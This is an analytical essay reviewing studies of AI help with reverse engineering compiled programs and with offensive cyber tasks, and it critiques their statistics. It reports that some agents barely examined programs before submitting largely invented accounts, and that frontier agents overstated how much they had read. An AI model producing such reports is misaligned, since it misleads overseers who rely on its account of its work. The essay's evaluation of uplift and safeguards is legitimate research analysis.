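Elsewhere in the paper, Basque and colleagues give novices an unaided rate of 0.06, compared with 0.08 for experts, to check that the self-described experts really were better. They describe this comparison as covering only sessions without AI, but it probably covers all sessions, because the scores they give alongside it, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, match each group's average over every session. The numbers fit together if the 0.06 is also an average over every session. Rates of about 0.037 without AI and 0.074 with it would round to 0.04 and 0.07, differ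 by a factor of two, and have an average that rounds to 0.06.

The near-doubling is therefore plausible, but a rate can double because people learn more or because they stop sooner. Basque and colleagues don't give scores and times separately for sessions with and without AI. They do give them for each group and program, averaged over both kinds of session:

| | Network server | Encrypted file manager |
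|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.38 points in 65 minutes | 4.21 points in 69 minutes |
| Novices | 3.79 points in 71 minutes | 2.46 points in 70 minutes |

The design team had estimated that experts would need up to one hour per program and novices up to two. The novices stopped after about as long as the experts, but had understood less. Novices with AI who matched the experts' rate would understand as much as the experts only if they also worked for about as long.

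The checklist may also favour AI, because models are especially good at recognising standard algorithms. On 13 functions implementing well-known algorithms, the models' suggested names matched the meaning of the originals 85% of the time, compared with 66% for names that people chose. Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print a p-value of 0.4, probably a misprint for 0.04. On 37 other functions, the models' names matched 57% of the time and people's 65%, which was not a significant difference.

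A novice who earns two points in an hour without AI would double that rate if a model also named two standard algorithms immediately, even if they understood the rest of the program no better. One novice said that the model had recognised two algorithms almost instantly, which left more time for the interesting parts. This helps, but someone looking for a flaw often also needs to know how the program uses an algorithm. The researchers are keeping the participants' accounts private, so nobody else can check how many of the novices' extra points came from naming algorithms.

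The two programs may not have been equally hard, either. Both groups scored more than a point lower on the file manager than on the server, though Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between the programs in sessions without AI. They also write that 43 of the 48 participants agreed that the programs were similarly difficult, but the table in their appendix shows 31 agreeing and 12 disagreeing. If more novices happened to have the AI for the server than for the file manager, some of their apparent gain came from the easier program. The researchers' summary on the website of EURECOM, a French research institute where one of them works, describes the novices' gain as consistent across both programs, which counts against this explanation, but it gives no figures.

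### Why the expert result is uncertain

Experts' average understanding rate was slightly higher with AI, but the difference was not significant. Basque and colleagues summarise this as "LLM usage does not impact experts' program understanding rate", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Each participant worked both with and without AI, but the researchers compared the two sets of sessions as if they came from different people, which loses much of the advantage of a crossover design. If about two-thirds of experts work within a factor of two of the typical speed, a test with 24 sessions with AI and 24 without would detect a 1.5-fold speed-up only about half the time. The real spread may have been wider, since among all participants using AI, the ten with the highest rates averaged 0.17 points per minute and the ten with the lowest 0.02.

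The comparison between experts and novices has a similar problem. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the first group gained more. Basque and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between the two gains, which they would need to show this. It is reasonable to read their data as showing that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but the evidence is weaker than the two headline results suggest.

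Experts may have gained little overall because AI sped up their work on some functions and slowed it on others. The time they spent differed significantly with AI on six functions. Four of these implemented standard algorithms, and experts with AI were at least 248% faster on them. The other two contained logic specific to the program, and experts with AI were at least 314% slower on them. They also returned to one of these two functions up to 14 more times on average.

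The paper is inconsistent about how much time AI saved. According to the abstract, known algorithms were triaged "up to 2.4× faster", but the introduction reports a 238% reduction in analysis time, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The safest reading is that experts with AI analyzed the four standard algorithms in less than half the time.

Even that would save only a small part of an hour. Experts spent about two and a half minutes per function on average. If all six functions took that long without AI, using the model would save about six minutes on the four standard algorithms and add more than ten on the other two. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts spent the time they saved on the harder code. This could be worthwhile if it helped them understand that code better, but their understanding rate did not clearly rise.

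Results for individual functions may also be unstable. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report on a website for security researchers, appears to give interim figures from the same experiment. People with AI saved around 60 seconds on average, and times differed significantly on only 4 of 51 functions. On three of those four, people with AI took more than twice as long. The progress report doesn't separate experts from novices, which may explain some of the difference from the published result. Still, the interim figures are a reason not to rely too much on results from six functions.

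At least 20 of the 24 experts thought that AI had helped them understand functions faster, since 44 of all 48 participants agreed that it had. They may have been right about some functions and still gained little on the program as a whole. EURECOM's summary compares this with METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. Its explanation is the time people spend checking and correcting a model's answers. That may be part of the reason, but the experiment did not measure checking time separately.

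### Names, comments and the timing of questions

With AI, participants ended up with more names, comments and data types in their files. The average rose from 54 to 84 for experts (56%) and from 41 to 67 for novices (63%). Both increases are below the "at least 66%" stated in the abstract.

Only the additions that people made by hand were associated with higher understanding scores. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what a function does, and that people skip this step when the model supplies the name. That would fit Brooks's top-down theory of comprehension. But better understanding could also lead people to make more additions by hand, because they find it easier to name the parts of a program they understand.

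People who asked for a summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates (a correlation of 0.40). They may have learned from the summary, or they may have been the people who could tell whether it was right.

Basque and colleagues also compared the ten participants with the highest rates when using AI to the ten with the lowest. The top ten made an average of 29 queries and the bottom ten 37, but the difference was not significant. The top ten made 1.7 queries per function, compared with 3.4 for the bottom ten, and about half as many queries about longer functions. Nine of the top ten usually asked all their questions about a function the first time they looked at it. The researchers conclude that models help most when someone first looks at a function, and less with repeated questioning.

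This comparison can't establish whether that is good advice, because people who are stuck on a function have a reason to ask again that people who understand it straight away don't. Testing it would require randomly assigning when people could use the model.

Prior practice with models seemed to make little difference to how quickly people understood the programs. Those who often used models for reverse engineering made 20 queries on average, compared with 35 for the others, but were not significantly faster.

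### Vulnerabilities that were not there

Participants asked the plugin to look for vulnerabilities only 34 times. Those who used this feature more often tended to score lower on understanding (correlation of −0.35), though they may have used it because they were already struggling.

Three participants described a nonexistent memory flaw in the network server. The model had suggested the flaw to each of them, each time in a different function. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions, and according to the slides, all three submitted a wrong solution early. They could not run the program, which may have made this worse. Most of the reverse engineers studied by Votipka and colleagues ran programs to settle such questions.

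Misunderstandings were no more common with AI overall. Twenty of the 96 accounts contained at least one, ten from people with AI and ten from people without it. However, only people with AI described something that did not exist. EURECOM's summary overstates the harm by attributing false leads in about 20% of sessions to AI suggestions, because half of the accounts with misunderstandings came from people without AI.

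The slides report three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, which makes the models look more reliable than they were. The researchers found these three in participants' final accounts, so the count misses wrong answers that people noticed and discarded. Many of the models' suggestions were at least unhelpful, since 43% of the names they proposed for functions other than standard algorithms did not match the meaning of the original names.

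The vulnerability feature's task was also difficult because the plugin gave the model the decompiled text of only one function at a time, and flaws often depend on how several functions work together. The feature's poor results are weak evidence of how well models find flaws when they can search a whole program.

### Better names without better understanding

Published tools for reading compiled programs rarely come with experiments like this one. Their developers usually measure how closely the names a tool recovers match those in the original source code, and assume that closer matches make the program easier to understand. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested this assumption on 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, including 30 students and nine professionals.

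Each participant read four decompiled functions of up to 50 lines, taken from open-source projects, and answered two questions about each, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. Participants saw, at random, either the decompiler's ordinary output or the same output with names and data types from DIRTY, a specialised machine-learning tool that, unlike a chatbot, can't answer questions.

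The recovered names did not significantly improve speed or accuracy. People who had them took an average of 26 seconds longer per question, with an approximate 95% interval from 7 seconds faster to 59 seconds slower. Since questions typically took a few minutes, the names are unlikely to save much time on these functions. The accuracy result is less precise. The odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower with the recovered names, but the data are compatible with anything from 41% lower to 45% higher.

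Plausible but incorrect labels misled many people reading one function. DIRTY's labels correctly indicated that the inputs included a tree of data and another function to apply to it, but the labels on two of the inputs were swapped. Almost everyone who saw the ordinary output matched the inputs to their purposes correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's labels got them wrong. Those who answered correctly had checked how the code used each input, while those who answered incorrectly had mostly trusted the labels. Across all the questions, people who gave wrong answers rated DIRTY's data types as more helpful.

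Participants still strongly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's, which are often a letter and a number. An analyst's preference for a tool is therefore poor evidence that the tool improves understanding.

Yang and colleagues then compared several similarity scores with people's performance on the functions that DIRTY had labelled. Jaccard similarity and BLEU measure how many short sequences the recovered and original names share, so "size" and "length" count as unrelated. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. Twelve experienced programmers also rated how similar the names were.

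| Similarity score | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| BERTScore | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Programmers' ratings of variable names | 0.26 | −0.12 |

People gave more correct answers on functions with higher BERTScores, the only correlation that clearly supports the idea that names closer to the originals make code easier to understand. Higher scores on the other similarity measures were correlated with slower answers, and for two of those measures, also with more mistakes.

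There were only four functions, so one difficult function with well-recovered names could produce the whole pattern, which doesn't mean that better names make code harder to understand. BLEU and two other scores had the same correlations to four decimal places, probably because they ranked the four functions in the same order. The correlations also concern how well people did on the labelled functions, and the gain from the labels could follow a different pattern. The experiment does show that a high similarity score can't replace a test of people's understanding.

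### Smaller models, newer models and larger programs

Few other experiments have timed people reading compiled programs. The usability discussion in the survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) cites only two tools whose developers measured how long people took. The other studies it describes collected opinions and ratings.

In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) measured whether students on a reverse engineering course could work out the intent of a small piece of malware, written for the experiment, within three hours. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first received comments and chat from REx86, a small open-weight model trained on machine instructions. The second received them from the same model without that training, and the third had no AI.

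Eight of 15 students with REx86 succeeded, compared with five of 16 with the untrained model and three of nine without AI. These groups are too small to show whether either model helped. Lea and colleagues report a p-value of 0.916 for REx86 against no AI, but that tests whether REx86 made students less likely to succeed. The p-value for the test they intended, whether REx86 helped, is about 0.30, which is still far from significant. They excluded 17 students who had done badly on earlier assignments, which would have hidden some of the benefit if AI helps weaker readers most.

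These models are small enough to run on one high-end graphics card, and even those in Basque and colleagues' experiment are now far behind the best. No published repeat of that experiment with 2026 models has turned up. Doria and colleagues used the same two programs in October 2026, but had newer models analyse them without human help, so their results don't show how much the models help a person. Better models might save experts some of the time they spent following false leads, but might also make people more willing to accept an explanation without checking it.

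The programs were much smaller than most software that reverse engineers work on. Together, the two had about 900 lines of source code, whereas the programs in Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, average about 16,900 lines each. An expert can look at every function in a small program with 26 functions within an hour. Neither Basque and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested whether a model helps people find their way around a large program.

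*BinXSight* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups a program's functions into modules, has GPT-5.4 summarise the modules it considers most important, and combines the results into a summary of the whole program. Liu and colleagues tried it on 110 programs with an average of 3,429 functions, and it took about 24 seconds per program after decompilation.

They then recruited 15 engineers with at least seven years' experience and 12 doctoral students with at least three. Each participant reverse engineered ten of the programs and then rated two unlabelled summaries of each, one from BinXSight and one from the best of five alternative methods. BinXSight's average ratings were between 7.05 and 8.00 out of 10 on five questions about quality, compared with 3.95 to 4.49 for the alternatives. Having already studied the programs made the raters better judges of accuracy, but it also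 means the ratings can't show how much time reading a summary first would have saved them.

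## Results for AI agents working alone

In the experiments so far, a person read the program, with or without a model's help. In October 2026, Doria and colleagues had AI agents do the whole job. The team reused the network server and the encrypted file manager from the experiment by Basque and colleagues, and the 48 participants' written accounts and recorded actions, so agents and people can be compared on the same code.

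The researchers tested nine models. They classed GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as frontier models. The other six were open-weight, ranging from one that fits on a single graphics card to Kimi K3, which needs far more hardware. Each model analysed each program five times. It used the same decompiler as the human participants and, like them, could not run the program. It then wrote up its findings, which could earn up to seven points on the original checklist. The researchers left out the eighth point, which was for a fully correct solution.

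### Testing whether agents are as good as people

An ordinary significance test can't show that agents are as good as people. It checks whether the data are surprising enough to reject the assumption that there is no difference. With only five runs per agent, it could easily miss a sizeable gap.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns computing researchers not to read "not significant" as "the same". Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the only support for equivalence was a test that had failed to find a difference.

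A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a new method is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. According to *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, it suits cases such as a simpler operation that surgeons expect to work about as well as the standard one. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept as unimportant. The test then assumes that the new method falls short by at least that much, and the method passes only if the data rule this out. Passing is therefore harder in a small or noisy study.

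Doria and colleagues set the margin at one point. On the file manager, the three frontier models as a group averaged 0.43 points below the best people, and the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 0.92, so the group passed. On the server, the group averaged 1.5 points below the best people, and the true shortfall could have been as large as 2.21, so it failed.

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6 on the file manager in all five runs, missing one fact each time. It passed easily, but the average doesn't show which fact it missed. The missing point may matter a lot if that fact is the weakness an attacker would need to know about.

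### How the agents scored

Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 participants on each program by understanding rate and took the top ten. They then compared the scores of these ten with those of the AI agents, ignoring time.

| | Network server | Encrypted file manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
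| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed the non-inferiority test on both programs. The frontier group failed the test on the server, but only because it included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. The other two models in the group averaged 6.7, the same as the best people.

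The three models' results are more impressive because they are compared with ten people chosen for doing well. But it isn't clear that the researchers chose those people by points per minute, as they describe. On the server, the top ten took 75 minutes on average, while the experts took 65. The top ten's 6.7 points in 75 minutes is about 0.089 points per minute, barely above the experts' 0.083, which is odd if these were the ten highest rates among 48 people. The scores of the three human groups also hardly overlap. Both patterns would make more sense if the researchers had ranked people by score.

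Some of the top ten probably had help from AI. Every participant had AI for one of the two programs, and the ranking covered all 48. Doria and colleagues still describe the ten as "unassisted" when discussing the study's limits. The agents may therefore have matched a mix of people working alone and people helped by older models.

Five runs show how consistently a model performs on these two programs, but give little evidence of how it would do on others. The programs and their source code were also public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen them. The checklist and the participants' accounts had never been public, so the models can't have memorised the answers from them.

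### A model as the grader

The agents produced 630 accounts across all the experiments in the study, and GPT-5.1 made 4,410 decisions about whether an account contained a given fact. Three people independently reviewed a sample of 200 decisions, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their consensus on 94.5% of them. At that rate, it would make about four mistakes in every ten accounts.

Such mistakes tend to pull scores towards the middle, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain. Suppose an account really contains a share θ of the facts. The grader recognises a fact that is there with probability q₁, and correctly rejects one that is missing with probability q₀. The share it credits will then average

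(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

If both probabilities were 0.945, an account with all seven facts would average 6.6 points and one with five would average 4.8, so the two-point gap would shrink to about 1.8. This makes a non-inferiority test slightly easier to pass, because a true shortfall of 1.1 points would look like 1. The actual errors can't have been spread this evenly, since two models scored zero on the server in every run, but the example gives an idea of their size.

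A grader could also favour particular models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as graders on checklists of yes-or-no items. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is right, GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate. But GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own wrong answers as wrong answers from an unrelated model. A grader can therefore be accurate overall and still be strongly biased in the few cases it gets wrong.

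Many graders also favoured other models from the same family, which matters here because OpenAI makes both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Hiding the author's name from the grader might not help much, since it removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

Bias towards OpenAI's models can't explain the main result, though, because models from Anthropic and Moonshot scored about as well as GPT-5.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was among the worst. GPT-5.1 may still grade accounts written by models more leniently than those written by people, who may describe the same fact less explicitly.

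### What the time comparison measures

On the server, the three successful models took an average of 628 seconds, compared with 4,498 for the top ten people, so the models were about 7.2 times as fast. On the file manager, they took 666 seconds, compared with 2,797, which is about 4.2 times as fast. Compared with the average expert, whose times Basque and colleagues report, the models were about 6.2 times as fast on both programs.

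The timing stopped when the agent finished its account, so these figures are not speed-up factors for experts. An expert still has to read the account, understand it and decide whether it is right before relying on it, and nobody timed those steps.

Suppose an expert would need 75 minutes to understand the server alone, and an agent delivers its account after 10.5 minutes. If the expert takes 30 minutes to read and check the account, the job takes 40.5 minutes, a speed-up factor of about 1.9. Counting only the expert's time, the factor is 2.5. If one account in five is wrong and the expert has to start again, the expert's average time rises to 45 minutes and the factor for expert time falls to about 1.7. If reading and checking take more than 64.5 minutes, the expert would have finished sooner without the agent.

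Basque and colleagues collected the human times in 2024 and 2025, so the comparison can't show how much time an agent saves over an expert assisted by a model from late 2026. The human times also appear to include writing the account, which a model does in seconds.

### How agents read, and how researchers present the code

The successful agents read the programs very differently from people. On the server, a median of 82% of the agents' moves between functions were between parts of the program that were not directly connected, compared with 7% for the best-performing people, who mostly followed the links from one function to the next. Return visits made up 8% of the agents' function views, compared with 86% of the people's. The pattern on the file manager was similar. Both groups eventually looked at about nine-tenths of each program, and the agents did not cover significantly more than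 the people.

People may have returned to functions so often partly because they can't hold much code in mind at once. A model keeps everything it has read in its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. The strongest agents used less than 6% of theirs.

The people also renamed things and added comments as they worked. The best agents never did, although they had tools for it. An expert who takes over from such an agent gets a written account, but not the labelled program a human colleague would leave.

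Some of the weaker models did much better when Doria and colleagues presented the same programs in other ways. Gemma 4 31B's score on the server rose from 3.2 to 6.8, which was enough to pass the non-inferiority test. The frontier models as a group did not improve significantly. A low score can therefore reflect a poor interface rather than a lack of ability.

### Larger programs

The server and the file manager are small enough for an agent to read all their code. To see how often this would be possible with other programs, Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real Windows and Linux programs and measured the length of the resulting code. Even with a context window of at least a million tokens (fragments of words), the code filled or exceeded the window for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications, with the other groups in between. Lists of machine instructions were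 about twice as long as the decompiled code.

A model may not understand a program even if the whole program fits in its context window. An agent can also read selectively, as people do, so it may still understand a program that is too large to fit. The percentages measure how often an agent would have to choose what to read, but not how well it would choose.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programs. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 16,900 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They graded agents on six tasks per program rather than on written accounts. An agent could complete these tasks, such as recovering files from an unknown format, only by working out how the program behaves. Vals AI's ReverseEngBench probably uses the same programs.

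One of their experiments helps to interpret the results on small programs. They gave GPT-5.5 eight versions each of three file-compression programs:

| Program | Versions fully solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 7 minutes |
| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 11 minutes |
| Private, full-sized | 3 of 8 | 97 minutes |

A model can work out a small program in minutes without having seen it before, so the models in Doria and colleagues' study could have scored highly even if the programs were not in their training data. But these scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do on a large program.

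Newer models do better on large programs. With the usual safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 82.3% of the program versions on which it produced a gradable result, in about 18 minutes each. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 were 31.5% and 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable result for 81 of the 262 versions, often because it refused on safety grounds, so it completed all six tasks for 57% of all 262.

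Spence and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra without safeguards or a spending limit. It succeeded fully on 88.0% of attempts and solved 99.2% of versions at least once in four attempts. But for 69 of the 262 versions, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The researchers could tell which answers were right because they had a private grader. Someone analysing a real program would have no such grader and would have to work out which of the agent's answers to believe.

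### An agent's report and a person's understanding

An agent can write a convincing account of a program it has barely examined. In the main experiment by Doria and colleagues, 17 runs scored zero. In about 70% of those, the agent took at most two meaningful steps to examine the program and then submitted a full account, most of it invented. Only open-weight models did this. A reader might have missed the problem from the account alone, but would have noticed it at once by checking the record of the agent's actions.

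Stronger models can mislead people in less obvious ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on reviewing collections of files. When the agents had to work without helper agents, they opened an average of 86.9% of the files, but their mean reading depth was only 67.0%. Requiring them to use helpers raised these figures to 97.3% and 87.3%, but reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading about how much the agents had read. For someone looking for flaws, a report that wrongly implies a complete reading is worse than one that discloses gaps, because the flaw may be in the part the agent skipped.

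*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether the record of an agent's work supports its report from the question of whether people trust the report. It mentions an earlier experiment in which a programmer relied on a comment describing something the code did not do. Someone reading an agent's account of a compiled program is in a similar position, but the code they would check it against is harder to read.

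Reading even a correct account of a program doesn't give someone the understanding they would have gained by analyzing it themselves. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research tasks to agents, argues that delegation shifts work from producing results to inspecting them, and that people who write code themselves are slower but come to understand it as they work. It also argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to check. This probably applies to reverse engineering, since an expert can't quickly confirm what an agent says about a program that would take the expert weeks to read.

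*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers some evidence of a trade-off between completing work and understanding it. The more participants led the work themselves, the less complete their final notebooks were (correlation −0.59), but the better they understood the result (0.73). These are correlations, so people who understood the task better may have chosen to do more of it themselves. Experts generally broke the work up and steered the model, but one trusting expert left almost everything to it and said they don't verify thousands of lines of code.

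### Whether an expert's time is still the right measure

A speed-up factor for experts assumes that an expert has to understand the program, which is still true of much defensive work. An analyst who tells a hospital that a device is safe has to be able to justify that conclusion, so the useful measure is how long the analyst takes to reach an understanding they can rely on, including time spent checking the agent. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that researchers should pay attention to how easily users can judge whether an agent's output is correct.

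Researchers have rarely measured how much AI agents working alone speed up the understanding of unfamiliar code. Hu and colleagues reviewed 48 published papers on language models in reverse engineering and found that the papers' assumptions about the analyst's role vary so much that it is hard to separate a model's ability from the help an expert gave it. Without a record of that help, readers can't tell whether an agent saved the expert's time or used it up in a different way.

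Attackers don't have to justify anything, and if they can check an agent's answers by trying them out, they mostly avoid the problem of choosing among several. An expert's comprehension time would be a poor measure of what such attackers could do. The agent's success rate, cost and running time, which Spence and colleagues report, would be better measures.

A study of experts would also miss any benefit to people who could not have understood the program at all without an agent, even if it measured the experts' speed-up perfectly.

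For experts, the number of programs they can cover may matter more than the time each one takes, as in Ptacek's argument about the shortage of expert attention. One expert could start agents on twenty programs at once and read only the accounts that look promising. Each promising program might still take 30 minutes to understand properly, but the expert would no longer have to spend an hour on each of the others to find out it wasn't worth the effort.

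## Checking whether faster understanding leads to more successful attacks

Most of the experiments described so far ended once someone had explained a program, changed it or answered questions about it, so they didn't measure whether people who understand code sooner also attack it more successfully. Measuring that requires a study of attacks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing frontier models.

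### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned such a study from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them worked without AI. RAND gave the other half access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

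Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system. The tasks involved network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND distinguished between novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

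RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but in a trial of this size they must be wide. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and 30% of those without AI completed the easiest chain. The 95% interval for an 18-point gain would then run from about a 3-point drop to a 39-point gain, and the trial would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting a true 18-point gain. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the levelling of skill seen in other studies, such as Basque and colleagues' study, where novices caught up with experts, but they call the evidence limited.

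RAND's study could hardly have detected any uplift on the harder chains. If AI had tripled the success rate on one of them from 1% to 3%, RAND would have expected about one success without AI and two with it. The result can't rule out a large relative gain, but it does show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people at this level to carry out these attacks.

Refusals may have reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a public chatbot would face refusals too, but one using a model without safeguards might not. If the models refused requests for exploits more often than requests for explanations, understanding would also have made up a larger share of AI's contribution than it would without safeguards.

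### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help people with every task in the chain.

A novice's first problems may have little to do with the target's code. They may not understand the question, know which tool to open or know what its output means, and a chatbot can help with all of this without explaining any of the program's code. Some network tasks may not require reading code at all. Help with onboarding therefore may not support the claim that AI helps attackers mainly through understanding, even though understanding usually comes early in an attack.

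AI may also help people succeed by keeping them motivated, which has even less to do with comprehension. Someone who gets the first answer quickly may keep working for hours when they would otherwise have given up, even if they understand the target no better. RAND randomly assigned access to AI but didn't vary the kind of help people could ask for, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

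The size of the trial also affects which kind of uplift it could detect. Suppose a chain has four questions, people must answer each one before trying the next, and without AI half of those who reach a question answer it. The table compares two ways AI might help. It could raise the success rate to 80% on the first question only, or to 60% on every question.

| People who have answered | Without AI | AI helps with the first question | AI helps with every question |
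|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 25% | 40% | 36% |
| Question 3 | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Question 4 | 6% | 10% | 13% |

With 39 people in each group, researchers would usually detect the 30-point gain on the first question. They would rarely detect any of the gains in the last column, even though help with every question leads to more completed attacks. RAND's larger estimates on the early questions suggest that AI helps with onboarding, but the trial could easily have missed modest help with execution.

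### Comparing only those who finished

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may also be biased despite random assignment, because AI can change who finishes, and the finishers in the two groups may be quite different people.

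For example, suppose that each group has ten people and eight hours. Without AI, five people in each group would need 3, 4, 10, 12 and 14 hours, and the other five would need more than 16. AI halves everyone's time. In the group without AI, two people finish, in an average of 3.5 hours. In the group with AI, five people finish, in 1.5, 2, 5, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 4.3. Comparing only the people who finished gives a speed-up factor of 0.8, as if AI had slowed people down. This happens because AI lets slower people finish, and their times raise the average.

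The speedup factor can also overstate the benefit of AI. If AI saved no time and the four-hour person quit in frustration at its refusals, only the three-hour person would finish. The factor would then be about 1.2, even though AI's only effect was to make one person quit.

More novices completed the easiest chain with AI than without it, so the 2.2 may be too low for novices who would have finished anyway. But so few people finished that it could also be too high. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting everyone and comparing how many in each group have finished by a given time. In the first example, five people with AI and two without it had finished after eight hours.

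Even if the factor of 2.2 is accurate, it applies to the whole challenge, not just to understanding the target. By Amdahl's law, faster understanding alone could produce that speedup only if understanding took at least 55% of the time without AI. For the technical participants' factor of 1.4, the minimum is 29%. Measurements of software developers make both shares plausible, so the times neither support the share claim nor rule it out.

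### The same challenges, given to agents

RAND's follow-up suggests that the trial's small gains are a poor guide to what AI can add. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

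RAND's researchers gave the agents simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. They intervened only a little, to get around processes that had stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by giving the agent to novices, some of whom might have trouble installing it or noticing when it is stuck.

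In at least one result, the model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about attacks on systems that someone has broken into before. The time and cost of that attempt are therefore lower than an attack on an untouched system would require.

The follow-up both used newer models and let them act on their own, so it can't show how much each change mattered. A trial of people using chatbots measures only the help those people manage to get. If they ask the wrong question, misread the answer or give up, the measured benefit can be close to zero even when the model could nearly do the job alone. Such a trial therefore can't set an upper limit on how much AI adds to attack capability.

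*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour capture-the-flag event at a university, where 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, could use an AI assistant on 17 new challenges. The researchers also ran four kinds of agent on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best of these twelve combinations earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points for about $96 in model fees, and would have come second overall. Choosing the best of twelve after the event somewhat overstates the agents' performance, but they attempted the same challenges as the people, and those challenges had never been public.

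Tang and colleagues read 2,299 chat messages and concluded that vague prompts and missing context often limited people more than the model's reasoning did. Many teams intended to work with the assistant step by step but handed over whole tasks as the competition went on. Less skilled participants sometimes repeated a request until they got an answer that worked. When people work like this, a higher score is weak evidence of how well they understand the target.

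However, some participants who knew little or nothing about these competitions used the assistant to learn the concepts they were missing. Tang and colleagues think this let them solve challenges they could not otherwise have attempted. Such learning would support the claim that faster understanding leads to more successful attacks, but the study had no comparison group without AI, and the researchers did not estimate how much of the teams' success came from learning rather than from delegating work to the assistant.

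In RAND's follow-up, the person giving the instructions did not need to understand the target, so AI's contribution can't have come mainly from improving that person's understanding. The agents still had to work out something about each target. Tests would need to score reading programs and exploiting them separately to show which ability accounted for the agents' improvement.

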